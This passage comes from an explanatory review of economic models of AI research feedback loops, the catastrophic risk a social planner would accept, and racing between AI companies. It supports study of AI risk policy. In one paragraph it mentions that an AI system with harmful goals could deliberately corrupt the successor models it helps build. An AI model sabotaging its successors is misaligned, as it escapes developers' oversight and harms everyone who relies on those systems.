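With the ratio so close to 1, a little extra feedback from outside software could decide the outcome. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in each sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software supplies more AI researchers to chip design, and better chips run more copies of the software. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth keeps accelerating if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

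A simplified version with only software and chips shows why automating a small share of research outside software can matter. Suppose λ/β is 0.9 for software, so that progress from software research alone would slow down, and 5 for chips, where the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly. If AI does all the software research and 5 percent of the chip research, the combined feedback is 0.9 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.15. This is above 1, so progress accelerates.

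Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. When AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output becomes infinite. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough for growth to keep accelerating. Automating 8 percent would double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods.

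The most important assumption is that no remaining human task can become a bottleneck. The model uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, like the one in the first section, in which enough of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI takes over tasks with a weight of 5 percent in output. A million times as much AI labour on those tasks would double total output, and a trillion times as much would quadruple it. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, even infinite AI labour on the same tasks would raise output by only 2 to 8 percent.

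The six-year figure also starts from full automation of software research, which the simulation assumes rather than predicts. It further assumes that past returns to research will hold at speeds nobody has seen. Davidson and his colleagues call it an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation, and note that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. They consider bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The six years are therefore better read as a fast case than as a forecast, and how quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks is still an open question.

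### More AI researchers, or better ones

Tadepalli tries to answer this for AI research. In the usual model, many weak researchers can replace one strong one, so enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work each chip does on those tasks.

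Progress accelerates only if two ratios are both greater than 1:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

A 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises each chip's research work by η percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent. As before, σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no additional researchers. The smaller of the two ratios therefore determines the long-run outcome.

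The ratio of 1.07 above is Tadepalli's efficiency return. For capability he uses the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test, he infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

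He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws, a figure he says is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, which is the more reliable result. Better data on efficiency would also be the most useful evidence, because it would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether progress accelerates.

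Even 49 percent may be too high. METR's test tasks may not resemble the mix of work at an AI company, where a project can take months. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, doubling the number of AI researchers would mostly lengthen the queue for chips. The one study that tried to measure how far researchers can replace experiments was inconclusive.

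### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and his colleagues begin with AI as it is today. They split the feedback into three steps and multiply their strengths:

(return to research) × (research gained per point of capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The calculation sets the return to research, λ/β, at 1 and measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which gives the last step a strength of 6.5 (4.5 divided by ln 2). Progress therefore keeps accelerating itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

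Only a rough estimate is available for the middle step. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI, but Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Multiplying the three steps gives a feedback strength of about 0.56. The productivity gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold for the feedback strength to reach 1.

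Cunningham and his colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Engineers' work is also only one input into research, so a gain in their productivity speeds up research by less. Both points suggest the true strength is below 0.56.

But other choices would push it up. If the return to research is 1.89, one of the estimates for language models, each point needs to add only 8 percent, so the reported 9 percent would be enough. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. For example, if productivity went from twice to four times its starting level over the last four points, each of those points added about 19 percent. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that AI progress already sustains its own acceleration,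 but very little reassurance about the next two years.

An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI eliminates the computing power that one of them needs, the total falls by half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other. AI might also get much better at problems with answers that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, without getting better at work that customers pay for. A developer's research would then speed up more than its income.

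Some algorithmic improvements only help when a company trains larger models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company buys more chips. They cite evidence that past progress favoured large-scale training. However, AI companies may have found such algorithms because they were buying more chips every year anyway. A company short of chips would have had more reason to look for improvements that don't require more of them.

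### What the companies report

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI already does. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its research and development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot check them because it has not published the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

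Even if the figure is right, research may speed up only a little. If Claude finished that 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. As with the ten-step job in the previous section, most of the speedup would come from automating the last few tasks.

The index also allows a crude check on Tadepalli's model. With his baseline values, the share of research that only people can do should shrink by about 72 percent in six months. The share that Claude did not lead shrank by only about a quarter. Using this slower rate in his formula lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8, below the threshold. The two measures differ, since AI may be capable of work that a company has not yet handed over to it, and six months is a short period. Still, the capability return looks much less certain to exceed the threshold than his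 calibration suggests.

Most of the other figures also come from the companies or from surveys of people who use AI:

| Measure, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic staff with Claude | about 4 times | survey of its own staff |
| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times | self-reports in a METR survey |
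| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day | about 8 times the 2024 level | company data |
| Share of research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 64 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models | company assessment |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power used for internal coding by AI | 100-fold rise in six months | company statement |

These figures all point the same way, but none of them measures how much faster AI itself improves. Lines of code are a poor guide to research results. OpenAI did not give the starting level for the hundredfold rise in its share, so the rise could be from 0.05 percent to 5 percent. People are also unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 study that measured experienced programmers' productivity found that AI made them slower, though the models have improved a great deal since.

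The time horizon is at least an outside measurement, and its growth has sped up. It doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Computing power was also growing quickly, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the acceleration came from AI speeding up research. METR's longest tasks also take humans only 16 hours, so the test cannot track further improvement in the best models.

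The companies could settle much of this by publishing internal figures. Cunningham and his colleagues ask them to report how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise lists visibility into automated research as its first priority. A company has some reason to refuse, because rivals could use the same numbers to work out how large its lead is.

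### How long each cycle takes

Equations like the one at the start of this section treat improvement as continuous. But a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and argues that it limits how explosive progress can become.

Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then. If the cycles take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they all finish within 2 years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so no such date exists even though the cycles keep getting shorter. A singularity is also impossible if no cycle can be shorter than some fixed minimum, however much each cycle achieves.

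If each doubling in the table's accelerating case needs one full cycle, and no cycle can take less than three months, the limit starts to matter after ten doublings. From then on, efficiency doubles every three months, so it grows 16-fold a year. After 7.5 years, when the original equation gives an infinite value, efficiency has doubled about 25 times, and the software is roughly 33 million times as efficient as at the start.

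Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Some cycles take seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the instructions and tools it works with, but these affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research. Training a better model takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He expects progress to move from the steady rate human researchers can sustain to a much faster steady rate set by machines, and eventually to level off. The growth rate would rise only during the transition between the two rates.

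This objection is strong against a literal six-year singularity, though hardly any researcher in the field expects infinite capability. It is much weaker against the claim that AI progress could become very fast. Growth can keep accelerating even at a fixed generation time if each cycle brings larger gains than the last. A 16-fold annual improvement would alarm a rival whether or not it ended in a singularity.

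Ord also warns that the choice of scale can create or hide an acceleration. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard player rating, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to define than intelligence and would show whether the cycle was getting shorter.

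Estimates of how far an acceleration would go before hitting such limits are little more than informed guesses. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports one that Davidson made in March 2025. He thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in a single year, and that ten years' worth was possible.

### What a developer gains by keeping its best model

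A company can profit from this feedback even if the acceleration is not self-sustaining. If the strength is 0.56, as in the rough calculation above, a first improvement leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large as the original, then a third 0.31 times as large as the original, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement. At a strength of 0.8 it would be five times, and at 0.9 ten times. The reward for putting more into research grows steeply as the feedback approaches the threshold, with no sudden change when it gets there.

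A developer can use its best model internally before anyone else has it. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster and the company keeps it to itself for three months, it does 3.6 months' worth of research in that time. That puts it about 18 days further ahead of a rival that would have used the model as soon as it came out. If the model makes research 50 percent faster, the gain is a month and a half. Neither gain is decisive on its own, but the company can repeat it with every new model, and each model arrives sooner because of the last.

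Selling access brings in money, which is the main reason not to hold a model back for long. But it also gives competitors a better research assistant and answers they can use to train their own models. A company with a strong model therefore has reason to release it late or to release a weaker version. Outsiders may then know little about what its best system can do.

The second choice is how to divide chips between serving customers and research. A chip that serves customers earns income now, while one that runs experiments or AI researchers brings the next model closer. Cunningham and his colleagues note that revenue also feeds back into research, because a growing company can buy more chips and data. But investors have paid for most of the spending at AI companies, based on what they expect those companies to become. As long as investors are willing to fund it, a company can use fewer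 chips to serve customers and more for research. Safety work competes for the same chips, and the stronger the feedback, the more progress the company gives up for every chip it assigns to safety.

Keeping discoveries secret can also work against acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and extends this comparison to several organisations. If they share improvements, progress across the industry can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation could achieve this alone. For example, suppose each improvement at one of three companies leads to further gains 0.6 times as large at that company and 0.25 times as large at each of the other two. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. With perfect secrecy, the total would be 0.6 in each company, and progress would slow. Secrecy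 may therefore protect a company's lead while slowing the field, though it also makes it harder for governments to see how close the field is to self-amplifying progress.

Early internal use also creates a safety risk. Ord notes that a single AI system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. A model that works on its successor can do this before any customer has used it, so the company has to test the model before using it for research, rather than just before release. Delay at that stage sets the company back most. If the new model speeds up research by 20 percent, a month of testing loses the company about six days of progress at the old speed. If it makes research three times as fast, the same month loses two months of progress at the old speed.

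## How much catastrophic risk growth could justify without any rival

A developer that tests a model for an extra month loses ground to its rivals, and everyone else waits a month longer for any benefits the model would bring. That delay would matter even if there were no rivals. To study it separately from competition, economists imagine a *social planner*, a single decision-maker who controls the technology and cares about everyone's welfare. Even a planner would accept some danger in return for growth. How much danger depends mainly on how strongly people who already have plenty value additional wealth.

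### When to switch the AI off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal the following year, gives the planner one choice: the number of years T to run an AI that raises consumption per person at a rate g and kills everyone with probability δ in each year. The planner picks T to maximise

e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability of surviving T years. The last is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consumption. Consumption starts at c₀ and grows for T years, and death counts as zero utility. The population N and the discount rate ρ scale the total but do not affect the choice. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then live at the new standard forever.

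One more year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption and ends everything with probability δ. The planner keeps going as long as δ·v(c) is less than g, and stops when

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. An AI that brings 10 percent growth is therefore not worth starting if its catastrophic risk exceeds about 1.7 percent a year. If growth is 5.8 percent, the average in Sytsma's Agent World, a risk of 1 percent a year is slightly too high.

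If the AI is worth starting, each year of growth makes people richer, so they have more to lose and get less out of the next rise in income. How quickly this happens depends on a number γ, the degree of risk aversion. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much. With growth of 10 percent and a danger of 1 percent a year, Jones gets these results:

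| γ | Years of AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In each row the planner stops when v reaches 10. At γ = 1, v equals 6 plus the logarithm of consumption, c, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so a 57 percent rise is enough.

If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is 5, and the planner never starts the AI in any of the three cases. Jones made up both hazard rates for illustration, and nobody knows the true rate to within a percentage point. The value of γ is also uncertain, but economists have tried to measure it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate. In Jones's model, at a danger of 1 percent a year, that would mean about 8 years of AI and a total risk of about 8 percent.

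### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

When γ is greater than 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility above a fixed ceiling. At γ = 2, a year of life at today's average consumption is worth 6 units, and a year with unlimited consumption is worth 7. Someone who values life this way should not accept more than a one-in-seven risk of death, even in exchange for unlimited consumption. In a second model, Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. Because this growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, the acceptable risk halves to about 7 percent.

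The second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment of adoption. The planner adopts AI if the risk is below a cutoff:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the cutoff so much because their value has no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year and adds a death rate of 1 percent, for a total of 2 percent. If AI halves the death rate, the total falls to 1.5 percent, and a constant stream of wellbeing becomes worth a third more. That alone would justify a risk of up to 25 percent. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss to the person who dies, so a large enough fall in the risk of cancer can make up for the risk of catastrophe.

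Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the cutoff. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure should carry little weight, because Jones chose a discount rate that nearly cancels the remaining death rate, which makes the value of the future rise about elevenfold. In his simpler example, with the same number of births every year, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

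All these cutoffs compare having AI now with never having it. A planner who can wait should be much more careful. With γ = 2 and a halved death rate, the cutoff is 29 percent. If the current risk is 20 percent, then under Jones's equations a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to about 17 percent or less. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option to delay, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing is optimal in some cases.

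### The price of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the cost of waiting at the centre of the problem. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as

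(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

where p is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any p below 97 percent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Like Jones's cutoffs, the 97 percent is a comparison with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Suppose people die at a yearly rate m before the launch and n after a successful one, and research reduces the risk at a rate s. It follows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

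(m − n)/(m + s)

With Bostrom's life expectancies, m is 1/40 and n is 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research reduces it by 10 percent a year, they should launch when it reaches 19 percent, which takes about nine and a half years. If research reduces it by only 1 percent a year, the starting risk is already below the threshold of 69 percent, so they should launch at once. If research reduces it by 50 percent a year, they should wait just under five years and launch at about 5 percent. Bostrom also finds that waits are longest when progress is moderately slow.

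However, the 1/40 rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, not 2.5 percent. People alive today have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. At the current death rate, the threshold with 10 percent annual progress would be about 6 percent instead of 19. The threshold would rise as these people age and their death rate increases, but over the first few years the case for waiting is considerably stronger than Bostrom's constant rate implies.

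In Bostrom's model, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life count for less. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it, and valuing each additional year less than the one before lengthens it again. He treats delay before the technology exists separately from a pause once it does. In many of his scenarios, the planner should reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because researchers probably learn fastest when they can study the actual system.

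During the pause, the planner can use safety test results to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe also has a 20 percent chance of failing any one test. It would pass three tests in a row about half the time, so although such tests can reveal a very dangerous system, passing them doesn't establish that a system is safe. The plan also assumes the planner can stop exactly when the benefits are within reach. Bostrom warns that a real pause could shift the work to less careful developers or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

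### What safety is worth

A planner can spend money as well as time on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year.

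That calculation assumes the money removes the whole risk. If it removed half, the justified spending would be half as large. In Jones's full model, which allows for uncertainty about how well the spending works, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1 percent is about $290 billion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent around $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though they think the relevant total was much larger.

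In the investment newsletter article *Preventing the terminator scenario*, Klement reports how Jones's estimate of the best level of spending to reduce AI risk changes with his assumptions. The best level is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk over the next ten years is half the main estimate, and 5.9 percent if spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half. Giving weight to children and grandchildren raises the best level to 29.5 percent.

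Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, which shows that a government can make sacrifices on that scale. But at the $10 million valuation, a 0.3 percent risk would have justified spending $30,000 per person, and 4 percent of GDP was only a few thousand dollars per person. The value of a life is estimated from people's choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job, and it may not carry over to payments larger than a year's income. No one knows whether researchers could turn $290 billion a year into much more safety, either. Even so, Jones recommends so much more than the world spends that his estimate could be ten times too high and still support spending more.

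### Dangers that speed can shorten

Jones's planner gives up growth to gain safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this trade-off often disappears when the world is already in danger. Like Gan, they distinguish the danger of having a technology (*state risk*) from the danger of developing it (*transition risk*). Advanced AI could bring both. In the two worst cases Jones describes, someone uses AI to engineer a deadly virus, or the AI itself wipes people out (Gilson 2026). The virus threat would last as long as people had access to such a system. Much of the danger from the AI itself might come when developers first turn it on.

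Moving faster through a period of state risk lowers the total risk. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year before it reaches safety. If this takes a century, the total hazard is 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. Moving twice as fast lowers the chance to 4.9 percent. If technology stayed at that stage forever, a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

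With transition risk, going faster may lower the total risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. If each step carries a fixed risk at any speed, hurrying only brings the risk forward. But if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, the total hazard doubles, even though the period is half as long. A later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the same point about experiments that become disproportionately dangerous when done faster. The 2025 abstract concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest choice when some state risk exists, but gives little guidance on whether AI development in particular should speed up.

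Growth can also reduce danger by making people more willing to pay for safety. In the 2024 paper, the hazard depends on the level of technology A and on the share x of potential consumption that society actually consumes:

hazard = constant · A^α · x^β

The hazard rises with better technology and falls as society gives up consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and spent all further growth on safety could make itself safer. A poor society has good reason to consume nearly everything. As it grows richer, another dollar of consumption adds less and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough to allow a chance of permanent survival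 only if γ is greater than 1.

In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in roughly 25 years, and then declines slowly. The chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise this by only 0.7 percentage points, so a jump that carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe would do more harm than good. With the simulation's numbers, the hazard eventually falls at one fifth of the economy's growth rate, which is 0.4 percent a year if growth is 2 percent. If growth were 20 percent, the hazard would fall by 4 percent a year, as long as governments raised safety spending as quickly as incomes rose.

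Safety policies might not keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. Faster technological progress can then reduce a world's chance of survival to zero. AI could easily produce this mismatch, because better models may speed up research long before parliaments pass new laws or inspectors learn to apply them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is about broad growth under policies that respond well, and they say explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

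### Who gains, who dies, and who decides

Adding up everyone's welfare can hide large disagreements. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average US consumption, and 13 to someone with twice the average. For 10 percent growth, the poorer person should accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year, and the richer person only up to about 0.8 percent. Bostrom similarly expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain from an earlier launch. Not everyone in these groups will agree. Haggstrom, who is 58 and criticizes Bostrom's paper in *full speed ahead*, finds the case for speeding up abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom allows for such differences, since people disagree about how large the risk is.

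These comparisons also assume that everyone shares in the growth. Suppose instead that all of it went to people who already consumed ten times the average. At γ = 2, even unlimited wealth would raise their wellbeing by only 1.4 percent, and everyone else would face the same danger with no gain. A planner would accept almost no risk for growth like that. But the people who run AI companies may want power or fame as well as consumption, and they may be more willing to take risks than most people. Jones (2025) suggests in a set of slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, which would put them closer to the first row of his table, where the acceptable chance of extinction is one in three.

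People who are not yet born have no say. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and notes that very long delays can be best if future people are counted. Jones includes them, but treats the death of a tenth of the population as no better than a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Each living person faces the same odds of dying in both cases, although only extinction rules out recovery. Jones accepts that people who care about this difference would choose lower risk cutoffs.

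Uncertainty about the risk should also make a planner more cautious than the most likely estimate would suggest. If there is a 90 percent chance that the one-time risk is 2 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 40 percent, the average is 5.8 percent. That exceeds Jones's cutoff of 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth at γ = 2, even though the most likely value is well below it. A test that revealed the true risk would let the planner launch if it were 2 percent and hold back if it were 40 percent. A planner who wants growth therefore has a reason to pay for good safety tests.

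### A benchmark for the damage done by racing

The risk that a single careful planner would accept is a standard for judging a race. Such a planner would run some risk even without a rival, so not all the danger in a race comes from racing. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* similarly concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors would accept more.

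A company without rivals can still take more risk than a planner would, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders. Suppose a planner would run a total risk of 3 percent, a single company 6 percent, and three competing companies 10 percent. The race is then responsible for four of the seven percentage points of excess risk. A common rule that made the companies act as one could remove those four, but the other three would remain until someone held the companies responsible for the harm to everyone else.

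Rivalry also limits how much safety can be expected from wealth. In a 2019 discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. A planner spends more on safety as incomes rise because it has no rival to fear, but a country with a rival may spend the same money on getting ahead.

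## A calibrated race between three AI companies

A company that fears losing to a rival may accept more danger than it would without one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

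A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues call e "enmity", but it is also the size of the prize, because a team gets e more if it wins than if a rival succeeds.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

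s = μ/(e·n)

With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, every team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If the prize is half as large, the chance falls to 33 percent. The formulas for better-informed teams give these chances of disaster, again with μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
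|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

The race is more dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when no team knows any of them. With full knowledge, the strongest team can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so in a close race it can take almost no precautions.

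More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

The model doesn't include time, so a team cannot wait for safety research to catch up. Nobody has measured μ or e. Gan adds time to the race and calibrates it by choosing numbers that make the model reproduce a particular scenario.

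### How Gan's companies compete

Gan's scenario has three equal companies. At full speed, each uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for research on stronger models and 5 percent for safety research. Each company chooses its share for model research once, for the whole period. Safety research stays at 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

Capability grows faster as models get better at research and as a company buys more chips. Each company's stock of chips doubles every six months, but quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. With the number of chips held fixed, research runs ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. A year of safety research at the normal rate builds up enough knowledge to cut the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

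A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If they survive, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. That is a factor of about 1.08 for a month and 2.5 for a year. A company one year ahead of both rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

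### What one more month costs

V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. In the full-speed scenario, a month of extra learning lowers it by 10.8 percent (a hazard of 0.108), and a month of extra exposure to existing systems adds back 2.6 percent, so V is a little over 8 percent. If developers learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative at every speed, and nobody would have a reason to slow down.

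Suppose B is $1 trillion and the prize is $3 trillion. Each company's stake is then $2 trillion, its own business plus a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one company delays by a month while the others do not, discounting costs it 0.25 percent of its stake, or $5 billion. Its chance of winning also falls by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points, which costs another $50 billion. The total cost is 2.75 percent of the stake.

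In return, the company makes only its own research safer, and its research causes a third of the industry's hazard. It therefore gains V/3 and accepts the delay only if V is at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percent. For N companies, the same comparison is

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that V has to clear:

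V ≥ N·r + κ(N−1)π

With three companies, this threshold is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. The threshold is much lower under a common rule. If all three companies arrive a month later, no company's odds change, and the industry gets the whole safety benefit and loses only one month's discounting. Delay is then worthwhile whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 percent.

Of the 8.25 percent that another month must save before a racing company will slow down, ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.50, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. This hurdle determines how fast the companies go because, in Gan's calibration, an extra month is worth less the slower they are already going. Racing companies stop slowing down at 50 percent research, where another month would save 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, they keep slowing down until another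 month would save only 0.25 percent.

| Case | Share of chips for research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three companies, speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
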